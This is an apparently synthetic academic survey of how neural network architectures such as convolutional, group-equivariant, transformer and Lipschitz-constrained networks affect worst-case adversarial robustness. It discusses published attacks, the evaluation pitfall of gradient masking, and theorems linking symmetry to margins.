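# Neural Network Architecture and Worst-Case Robustness: Evidence from Vision, Games and Reinforcement Learning

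## What architectures build in, and how worst-case robustness is measured

The architecture of a neural network determines which numbers each layer combines and where the same weights are reused. Training adjusts the weights but not the architecture. Two networks with different architectures can reach the same test score and still differ in how they fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a network get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that a type of network with an error rate below 1% on ordinary handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of digits altered in this way, although people could still read them.

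Most defences change how a network is trained. Others choose an architecture whose structure matches the data, in the hope of leaving an attacker less to exploit. Such structure often improves ordinary test scores, but those scores are averages over inputs that nobody chose to be difficult. Because an attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail, robustness to attack has to be measured separately.

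### Three architectures and their assumptions

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favours some solutions over others before the system has processed any data. A convolutional network (CNN) has strong ones. It applies the same small filters at every position of its input. A filter is a little grid of weights, often 3 × 3; at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. This treats neighbouring pixels as more closely related than distant ones, and it treats a pattern as meaning the same thing wherever it appears. If f(y) is the pixel at position y and ψ is the filter, the response at position x is

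(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x).

If the image is shifted by t, f(y − t) replaces f(y). Renaming the summation variable shows that the new response at x equals the old response at x − t, so the map of responses moves with the image and is otherwise unchanged. This does not always hold in practice, because shifting pushes some pixels off the edge of the image, and a layer that keeps only every second position preserves shifts by an even number of pixels but not by an odd number.

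Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, set out this derivation and showed that it breaks down for rotations. Their remedy, group convolution, applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. A grid of four pixels is enough to see the effect. Take an image with three bright pixels in an L shape, and a filter that matches it:

```
image      filter
1  0       1 -1
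1  1       1  1
```

The table gives the sum of products for each orientation of the filter, before and after a clockwise quarter turn of the image.

| | Filter as drawn | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image as drawn | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image turned 90° | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary convolutional layer with this filter computes only the left-hand column of numbers. Rotating the image lowers its response from 3 to 1, so the layer no longer detects the pattern unless it has also learned a rotated copy of the filter. Group convolution produces the same four numbers after the rotation, each shifted one place to the right. On a larger image, each orientation has a map of responses, and a quarter turn of the input rotates each map and moves it to the next orientation.

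The four orientations share one set of weights. But filters in deeper layers must cover four maps per feature, so Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the parameter count level. *Accelerated Rotation-Invariant Convolution for UAV Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that computation still increases by a factor of four, or eight if the layer includes mirror images. Two networks with equal parameter counts may therefore differ substantially in computation.

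A vision transformer (ViT) starts from much weaker assumptions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut an image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector, added a learned position vector, and passed the sequence through attention layers. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 vectors. An attention layer computes a weight for every pair of patches from their contents, and each patch's new vector is a weighted sum over all the patches. This calculation does not favour nearby patches over distant ones. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn that from data. Some structure is still built in, because cutting an image into patches is a local operation and every patch passes through the same weights. *An Image is Worth More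 Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) used single pixels instead of patches and still obtained better results than baselines with locality built in.

Architectures with weaker built-in assumptions need more training data, but with enough of it they can match the average-case accuracy of architectures with stronger ones. When trained without strong regularisation on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images, one of the transformers reached 87.76% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network pre-trained on the same data.

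### Equivariance, invariance and orbits

The behaviour in the table has a general definition. Let G be a group of transformations, such as the four quarter turns, and let gx be the input x after the transformation g. A network f is equivariant to G if

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every g in G and every x, where ρ(g) is a fixed rule for how the output changes. In the table, ρ(g) moves four numbers one place along. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) changes nothing, so that f(gx) = f(x). An equivariant network is one whose structure guarantees the equation whatever values the weights take.

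A classifier's final output usually needs to be invariant to rotation, because a cat on its side should still be labelled a cat. Pooling provides this invariance. Turning the image only rearranges the numbers being pooled, so any summary that ignores their order, such as a maximum, sum or average, stays the same. For example, the maximum of both 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 3, 1, 1 is 3. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a network for tissue images that ends with a pooling layer of this kind. For segmentation, where the output is a map of the tissue, the final layer has to keep the output equivariant, so that the map turns with the slide.

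Pooling over orientations after every layer makes a network less accurate than pooling only at the end, because once a layer discards the orientation of each feature, the network can no longer detect whether the parts of an object are in the right relation to one another. On randomly rotated digits, Cohen and Welling measured an error of 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network, 3.21% for one that pooled over orientations after every layer, and 2.28% for one that pooled only after the last layer.

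The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. The L-shaped image above has an orbit of four. An invariant network gives the same answer for every input in an orbit, but invariance guarantees nothing beyond that. The guarantee does not cover a turn of 20 degrees if the group contains only quarter turns, or a small change in pixel values, which generally produces an image outside the orbit.

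### Average case and worst case

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ gets the input x, with correct label y, more badly wrong. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss over the data:

E[ L(θ, x, y) ].

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed a maximum inside the expectation:

E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

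Here S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The formula still averages over inputs, so "worst case" refers to the change, not the choice of image. Results are usually summarized as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

Random corruption tests replace the maximum with a second average, taken over randomly drawn changes. This average can never exceed the maximum over the same set of changes, and it can be far lower. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their standard convolutional classifier scored 92.62% on unaltered images, 60.93% after a random rotation and shift, and 2.80% after the most damaging combination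 for each image. Shifts alone, of at most three pixels in each direction, lowered its accuracy to 66.17%, so the shift equivariance of its layers did not make the whole classifier shift-invariant.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the gap between worst-case and random pixel changes using a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who can change each input by ε raises the output by εmn by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. Random changes mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, random ±ε changes typically shift the output by about εm√n, so for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the attacker's effect is about 55 times larger. Training on random noise also gave little protection against an attacker. Networks trained on two kinds of noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarially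 altered digits, whereas training on such digits reduced the figure to 17.9%.

Shifted test sets also measure average-case robustness, because their images are fixed in advance rather than chosen to do the most damage to the network being tested. ImageNet-C applies 75 common corruptions to photographs, ImageNet-A collects real photographs of difficult scenes, and Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture while keeping the overall shapes. Average-case and worst-case tests can rank networks differently. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) got a convolutional network to match a transformer of similar size under strong pixel attacks, but found the transformer clearly ahead on shifted data.

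### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the target. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the allowed inputs as all z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where x is the original input and d is a distance. In a pixel attack, d is a norm of the change in pixel values. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, commonly 8/255 of the full range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

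A spatial attack rotates, shifts or warps the image. A small rotation looks harmless to a person but changes many pixel values by far more than the usual pixel budget allows. Protection against pixel attacks may not carry over to spatial ones. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained against pixel attacks kept 1.20% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, while a normally trained one kept 26.02%. On CIFAR-10 the network trained against pixel attacks did better, but both accuracies were low, at 6.02% and 2.80%.

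Patch attacks can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a sticker over many images, positions, sizes and angles. A classifier labelled a photographed banana as a banana with 97% confidence, but as a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside it. How widely a patch works depends on how the attacker made it. *AdvScene* (2026) reports that a patch optimised in one reconstructed scene generally loses its effect in another scene with the same kind of object.

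In a game, the attacker is an opponent who can play any sequence of legal moves, so the rules limit the attack in place of ε. Average-case performance is the win rate against ordinary opponents, and worst-case performance is the win rate against the opponent that does best against the program. The best-known attack on Go programs is the cyclic attack, which wins by leading them to misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring.

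The attacker's knowledge matters in all of these settings. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which describe how small changes to the input affect the loss. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs.

### Approximating the worst input

Nobody can try every allowed pixel change, so an attack approximates the maximum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does it in one step:

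x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

It moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which is exact for a simple linear classifier and rough for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π returns the result to the nearest allowed input. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points differed, but their losses were nearly the same, which suggests that other gradient methods would not find anything much worse.

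At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the training inputs against the current model, and the weights are then updated to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a wide network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same network scored 95.2% on clean images after normal training, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Results also depend on the attack used in training. With large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples became robust to FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Network size matters too, since small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image, while larger ones did not. Any comparison of architectures therefore has to hold capacity constant, because otherwise the benefit of a larger network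 may be mistaken for the benefit of a better structure.

A spatial attack has only three parameters (an angle and two shifts), but gradient-based search works poorly on them. Engstrom and colleagues tried all 775 combinations on a grid, which reduced their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 2.80%. Using 200 gradient steps instead reduced it only to 62.69%, so an evaluation by gradient descent alone would have greatly overestimated the classifier's spatial robustness.

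AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four methods, is the common check for pixel attacks. Two of the methods are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAttack's role in RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on more than 120 defence models.

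### Gradient masking

Drops of that size are usually caused by gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but the computed probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% accuracy under the attack on the standard loss and 40.22% under the full ensemble. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD exposed most of the difference.

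Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masking: one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger ε does not make attacks more successful, or unlimited changes to the input do not reduce accuracy to zero. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a model's gradients were not masked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this is unreliable because some masked models show none of the signs.

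Architecture can cause gradient masking. One defence replaced the usual activation function, the simple nonlinear step after each layer, with a rule that keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient becomes useless for finding attacks. The defence's published robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, the only one of AutoAttack's four components that uses no gradients, was the most effective.

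The stricter standard is an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they tested, nearly all of which had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test. A failed attack does not prove that no attack exists, which requires certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no allowed change to the input alters the answer.

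### Four answers to tell apart

Suppose two networks differ in structure but share the same training data and recipe and have similar size and clean accuracy. Structure lowers vulnerability if the more structured network has higher robust accuracy under the strongest attack anyone can adapt to it, and is no less robust under other threat models. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) claims this kind of benefit for networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers, citing higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD without adversarial training. Testing the same networks with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack could show whether the gain is real or comes from masked gradients, which FGSM and PGD cannot distinguish.

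If a network becomes more robust to pixel changes but less robust to rotations or patches, its vulnerability has moved from one kind of attack to another. Vulnerability can also move within one threat model. Images that fool network A may not fool network B, even though a new attack designed for B succeeds just as often. A test that only reuses the images made for A would then overstate B's robustness. Measuring B's robustness therefore requires a new attack on B, and measuring a game program's robustness likewise requires training a new opponent against it.

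Showing that architecture does not affect vulnerability requires equal robust accuracy, within the variation between training runs, at a level where a difference could have appeared. Bai and colleagues attacked a normally trained convolutional network and a normally trained transformer at a radius of 4/255, and the accuracy of both fell to 0.0%. At the far smaller radius of 0.001, the transformer kept 22.1% and the convolutional network 17.8%. The tie at zero shows that neither architecture is sufficient without adversarial training, but it is not evidence that the two are equally vulnerable.

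Structure raises vulnerability if the structured network has lower robust accuracy than the plain one. A successful attack on the structured network is strong evidence that it is weak, but the comparison also depends on the plain network's score. If the plain network scores higher only because its gradients are masked, a better attack will erase the difference.

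## What can be proved about symmetry and adversarial vulnerability

Unlike an attack, which can expose a weakness in one network, a proof can cover every network of a given kind and every change an attacker may make. However, the available proofs mostly concern classifiers that are linear, infinitely wide or untrained. Within those limits, a classifier with exact symmetry is equally robust at every input in an orbit, the set of inputs that the symmetry maps to one another. Whether symmetry makes the classifier more or less robust overall depends on the data and on which inputs are compared.

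### Symmetry copies robustness along an orbit

Suppose a classifier f is exactly invariant to a group of transformations, and each transformation g is linear and preserves the norm that limits the attacker. Suppose also that a change δ fools f at the input x, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The transformed change gδ then fools f at the transformed input gx:

f(gx + gδ) = f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) = f(gx).

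Since gδ is the same size as δ, it fits the same budget. The same argument applies to the inverse of g, which maps gx back to x, so every input in an orbit is equally far from the decision boundary. The largest share of a dataset's inputs that an attacker can fool is therefore the same before and after the transformation, as Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues state in *Can we have it all?* (2021).

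Circular shifts, 90-degree rotations and reflections satisfy the condition on the norm because they only rearrange pixels. A 20-degree rotation does not satisfy it exactly, because it blends neighbouring pixels.

The argument does not establish how robust a symmetric network is. For example, a classifier that predicts the sign of sin(K‖x‖) depends only on the length of x, so it is invariant to every rotation of the input space. But its prediction flips whenever the length grows by π/K, so no input is further than π/K from the other class. With K = 1,000, a change of ℓ2 size 0.0032 is always enough to change the prediction, and a larger K makes the classifier even less robust while preserving the symmetry. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient size and the margin of an equivariant network are constant along an orbit, and infer that such networks have stronger certified robustness. The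 sine function has both properties too, so they are not enough to support that inference.

The orbit argument is more useful for extending an existing guarantee. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) show in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* that if a model is invariant and a certificate covers some set of altered inputs, the certificate also covers every transformed copy of those inputs. They apply this to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p > 0.5 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no change of ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

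For a translation-invariant classifier of point clouds (sets of points in space, such as laser scans), the extended certificate ignores the average displacement of the points when measuring the size of a change. Moving each of 1,024 points by one unit in the same direction is an ℓ2 change of 32, which is far beyond a typical certified radius, yet the certificate covers it. For translations, this is the best guarantee derivable from p and the invariance alone, while for rotations a more careful calculation certifies more. These gains are for a model with a given p and do not show that an invariant model reaches as high a p as an ordinary one.

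*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) changes the definition of robustness so that the distance between inputs ignores the task's symmetry. A molecule and a rotated copy of it, for example, count as identical. If the output should rotate with the input, the definition accounts for the rotation before comparing outputs. Equivariant models make robustness easier to achieve and prove under this definition. This is unsurprising, because the attacker is allowed to apply the symmetry to the input, and that alone can make an ordinary model fail.

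### A linear classifier that must ignore shifts

For linear classifiers, one can calculate both the level of robustness and its distribution. Such a classifier compares w·x with a threshold T, where x is a signal with d values. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) required the classifier to put all circular shifts of a training example in the same class. A circular shift moves the values along the signal, and those that fall off one end re-enter at the other.

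If w·x is below T for every shift of x, the average over the shifts is below T too. Across all d shifts, each value of x meets each weight exactly once, so the average is

(1/d) (Σ wᵢ) (Σ xᵢ).

The average of the classifier's output over all shifts of x depends on x only through its sum, or equivalently its mean brightness. This average must lie below T for examples of one class and above T for examples of the other. The classifier can therefore separate the two classes only if every example of one is darker on average than every example of the other. For example, if a cross and a ring contain the same number of white pixels, no choice of weights will separate them in all their shifted positions.

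The same average determines the best weights. Let w have length 1. The gap between the classes over all shifts can be no larger than the gap between the averages, which is Σ wᵢ times the difference in mean brightness. The sum Σ wᵢ is largest when every weight equals 1/√d. With equal weights, shifting the signal does not change w·x, so the gap over all shifts equals the gap between the averages.

Singla and colleagues use two images to show how shift invariance can reduce robustness. One has a single white pixel (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other has a black pixel (value −1) in the same place. A linear classifier separating only these two images can put all its weight on that pixel. The margin is then 2, and each image is a distance 1 from the boundary, so an attacker has to erase the dot to reach it. If the classifier must also give the same answer for every shifted version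 of each image, it can use only the sum of the pixel values, which is 1 for the first image and −1 for the second. For images with d pixels, the margin shrinks to 2/√d and the distance to 1/√d.

For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. The attacker subtracts slightly more than 1/784 from every pixel. The white dot looks the same, but the sum of the pixels is now negative, so the classifier labels it black. In the ℓ∞ norm, robustness falls further, from a required change of 1 per pixel to 1/784. When Singla and colleagues trained real networks on this pair of images, it took a change of about 1 to fool the fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, and about 1/√d to fool the shift-invariant convolutional network.

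### Extending the dot example to infinitely wide networks

Those trained networks were not linear, so the linear theorem does not explain their behaviour by itself. Singla and colleagues close part of the gap by taking two-layer networks to the limit of infinite width. In that limit, training by gradient descent on squared error amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input z from its similarity to each training input. The similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture and the way the weights start out. For a fully connected network without bias terms (constants added before the activation function) it is

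k(z, x) = (1/π) [ 2 (z·x)(π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ ],

where φ is the angle between z and x.

If the training set consists of an image x with label +1 and its negative −x with label −1, as with the two dots, the prediction is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). The sine terms cancel, leaving 2 z·x. The network therefore has a linear boundary despite its nonlinear units, so for the dot images only the dot's own pixel affects the prediction.

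For a convolutional network that averages over all positions before its output, the kernel is the average of k over all pairs of patches, one from z and one from x. The same cancellation leaves a sum of products over all pairs, proportional to (Σ zᵢ)(Σ xᵢ), so again the boundary depends only on mean brightness and the distance is 1/√d.

The assumptions are restrictive: two layers, infinite width, no biases, circular shifts, averaging over all positions, and a training set of one image and its negative. The nonlinear terms cancel because of the last assumption. With ordinary training data they do not cancel, and a shift-invariant network can respond to local patterns such as edges. The theorem also requires an invertible kernel matrix, which excludes images whose pixels sum to zero. For such an image, x and −x are equally similar to every input, so the infinitely wide convolutional network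 could not separate them.

This proves that shift invariance can severely reduce robustness, but not that it usually does. Singla and colleagues report that shift-invariant networks were also less robust on real images, but that the convolutional network was more robust on artificial classes built from sine waves.

### Why another theorem points the other way

*On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Chen and Zhu, 2023) proves that symmetry improves the margin. Steerable networks are a broad family of equivariant networks that includes group convolution, and the linear ones have no activation functions. The proof assumes training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using an exponential loss on data that some invariant linear classifier can separate. The trained network then converges in direction to the invariant classifier with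 the largest margin.

Two further results hold when the transformations preserve the ℓ2 norm. An ordinary linear network trained on all transformed copies of the data converges to the same classifier as the steerable network trained on the originals alone. If both networks train only on the originals, the steerable network's margin over all the transformed copies is at least as large as the ordinary network's.

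If a linear classifier has a positive margin on a test that includes whole orbits, making it symmetric never reduces that margin. Averaging the classifier's weight vector β, of length 1, over the group gives an invariant vector β̄. The score of β̄ on an example is the average of β's scores over the example's orbit, so it cannot be worse than β's worst score there. Averaging also cannot make the vector longer, so rescaling β̄ to length 1 cannot shrink the margin.

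The dot example satisfies both theorems. The table gives the smallest distance to the boundary for images of 28 × 28 pixels.

| | Ordinary, trained on the two images | Ordinary, trained on all shifts | Shift-invariant, trained on the two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on the two images | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Tested on all shifts | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Singla and colleagues compare the left and right columns in the upper row and find a 28-fold loss of distance. Chen and Zhu compare the same two classifiers in the lower row, where the invariant one does better. The ordinary classifier's distance is 1 only for a dot in the training position. A dot anywhere else scores zero, which puts it on the boundary. In the middle column, an ordinary network that learns from data to handle all shifts loses just as much distance as the invariant one, which suggests that the architecture is not really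 the cause.

The relevant row depends on the application. If objects can appear anywhere in the image, robustness at a single position is of little use. If they always appear in the same place, as with centred digits, shift invariance is unnecessary, and the upper row shows how much robustness it sacrifices.

The loss of robustness also depends on the symmetry group. For an image and its negative, the invariant classifier's distance to the boundary equals the length of the orbit average, which is the image obtained by averaging all transformed copies. Averaging a dot over 784 shifts leaves a length of 1/28, while averaging it over four quarter turns leaves 1/2. An image that is already symmetric keeps its full length. The dot example is therefore close to the worst case, and its 28-fold loss does not carry over to networks that are equivariant only to quarter turns.

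Chen and Zhu also bound the error rate on new data, which is an average-case quantity. For an ordinary linear network, the main term of the bound is 2R‖β₀‖/√n, where n is the number of training examples, R is the length of the longest input, and β₀ is an invariant classifier that gives every input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For the steerable network, the length of the longest orbit average replaces R. With dots in random positions, the term is 56/√n for the ordinary network and 2/√n for the steerable one, so the steerable network needs 784 times fewer examples to reach the same value. These are upper limits, and the true error rates may be closer together. The averaging that greatly reduces the distance in the upper row of the table also improves the average-case guarantee.

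### Convolution without pooling

A convolutional network that does not pool over positions has a separate weight for each position in its final layer, so the network as a whole is not invariant. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies the two-layer linear version, with filters as wide as the input. This network can represent exactly the same classifiers as a fully connected linear network, but training the two by gradient descent leads to different classifiers.

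For a linear classifier with weights w and no bias, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. Training that finds the smallest weights in some norm, while keeping w·x on the correct side of zero by at least a fixed amount for every example, therefore maximises robustness to attacks limited by the dual norm.

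On separable data, gradient descent leads a fully connected linear network to the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which make it as robust as possible to ℓ2 attacks. It leads the convolutional network to the weights whose Fourier coefficients, the strengths of their component frequencies, have the smallest total magnitude. These weights make the network as robust as possible to an attacker who can change every frequency of the input by up to a fixed amount. Each network is at least as robust as the other to the attack for which its weights are optimal, so here the architecture affects which attacks a network resists best, and neither architecture is more robust overall.

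The training algorithm matters as much in this setting. Faghri and colleagues show that coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, gives a linear model the greatest robustness to ℓ∞ attacks instead. We therefore cannot describe an architecture's robustness without specifying the optimiser.

### A trade-off that belongs to the data

The theorem of Kamath and colleagues concerns accuracy on an artificial data distribution, measured after a random shift (spatial accuracy) and under an ℓ∞ attack (adversarial accuracy). The construction adapts one from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

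The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong coordinate X₀, which equals Y with probability p, and d weak coordinates. Weak coordinate t is normal with mean 2cₜY/√d and variance 1, where the signs cₜ form a fixed pattern. A single weak coordinate carries almost no information about the label. But the sum Σ cₜXₜ has mean 2Y√d and standard deviation √d, so its sign is correct about 97.7% of the time.

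The random transformation shifts the weak coordinates in a circle and leaves X₀ in place, as a quarter turn of an image moves the pixels around a fixed centre. Kamath and colleagues take the pattern from an error-correcting code, so it differs from each of its shifted copies in at least 3/8 of the positions. As a result, when p is close to one half, the best classifier for unshifted data is at least 97% accurate on that data but at most 85% accurate on shifted data. In the original version by Tsipras and colleagues, all the weak coordinates have the same mean, so shifting them makes no difference.

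The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 4/√d. This is just enough to turn the mean 2cₜY/√d into −2cₜY/√d, which makes the weak coordinates look as though they came from the other class. Flipping X₀ would take a much larger change. Kamath and colleagues prove that if adversarial accuracy is at least 1 − η, spatial accuracy is at most ηp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, an adversarial accuracy of 99% would therefore limit spatial accuracy to at most 19%. Their converse bound is much weaker, since at a spatial accuracy of 99% the upper bound on adversarial accuracy is still about 94.8%.

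The 19% figure describes a case that cannot occur. A classifier that scored 99% when the attacker reversed the weak coordinates would be wrong on most unaltered inputs, so the attacker could defeat it by changing nothing. If a is the accuracy on unaltered data, adversarial accuracy can exceed neither a nor 1 − a(1 − p)/p. These limits are equal when a = p, so adversarial accuracy never exceeds p. A modified theorem in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* leads to the same conclusion. Because the attacker can imitate a shift by moving the means, an adversarial accuracy of 99% would imply a spatial accuracy of at least 74% for quarter turns, which contradicts the 19% cap.

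The theorem also doesn't prevent a classifier from doing well on both measures. One that outputs the sign of X₀ scores 95% on each. Under this distribution, however, a classifier can't score far above 95% on shifted data without losing adversarial accuracy, because any gain has to come from the weak coordinates, which the attacker controls.

The original theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that, at p = 0.95, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with at least 96% has at most 76%. The same inequality applies to spatial accuracy, because the attacker can imitate a shift and reverse the means in one step. A spatial accuracy of 96% thus limits adversarial accuracy to 76%, a far tighter limit than the published converse gives.

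These theorems hold for every function from inputs to labels, whether a convolutional network, a transformer or a lookup table computes it, so they cannot explain why one architecture is more robust than another on the same data. Tsipras and colleagues describe the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy as a property of the data distribution. They also prove that, for a linear classifier, the training objective determines which kind of accuracy is favored. Standard training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while training against the attacker gives p for both. An architecture could matter if it kept the network from combining the weak coordinates, since relying on X₀ would then be the best remaining option.

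This distribution is unlikely to resemble photographs closely. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues requires perturbations that are large relative to the separation between classes, and concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. This argument relies on the separation found in standard image datasets and does not guarantee a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on all new images. Kamath and colleagues observed a gradual trade-off in trained image networks, but they acknowledge a gap between this observation and their theorem.

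### Untrained convolutional networks

A more recent result depends on the network and hardly at all on the data. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, studies networks with random weights, as they are before training. An input has n positions with d channels each, so d now counts channels, not pixels. For any fixed input, with high probability over the weights, some perturbation of relative size about 1/√d flips the sign of the output. A fully connected network is the special case n = 1, and the best earlier bounds for that case are essentially the same size. These bounds therefore give no sign that sharing weights across positions makes a network more robust at the start of training.

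The proof uses the orbit of an input, meaning all the inputs produced by applying one rotation to the channel values at every position. This mixes the channels but leaves the image upright. Randomly drawn filters are as likely as their rotated versions, so the output has the same distribution at every point of the orbit. If the activation function is odd, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), and d is even, the output is positive on one half of the orbit and negative on the other, apart from points where it is zero. In high dimensions, almost every point of the orbit lies close to any set that fills half of it, so the input almost certainly has a near neighbour with the opposite sign. A second theorem covers networks of fixed depth with the more common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero.

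Daniely proves that these altered inputs exist but gives no method for finding them. The bound is informative only when there are many channels, and a colour photograph has three. The proof also relies mainly on the weights having a distribution that is unchanged by every rotation of the channels, which is no longer true once the weights have been fitted to data.

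## Networks built to limit their own sensitivity

Designers can limit how strongly a network responds to any change in its input by building the limit into every layer. This limit determines how robust a classifier is, whereas exact symmetry only makes it equally robust along an orbit. Networks with such a limit are the clearest example of architecture improving worst-case robustness, because each prediction comes with a proof that small enough changes to the input cannot alter it. However, they are less accurate on unaltered images.

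### From layers to a guaranteed radius

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

Distances here are ℓ2 norms. For a linear layer, the smallest such L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. When one layer feeds the next, the stretching factors multiply, so a network of K layers satisfies

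L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. Researchers call such a network 1-Lipschitz.

Now let M be the margin between the highest class score and the runner-up. If the vector of scores moves a distance r, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·r, which happens when one falls by r/√2 and the other rises by r/√2. A change δ in the input moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so it reduces the margin by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

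‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

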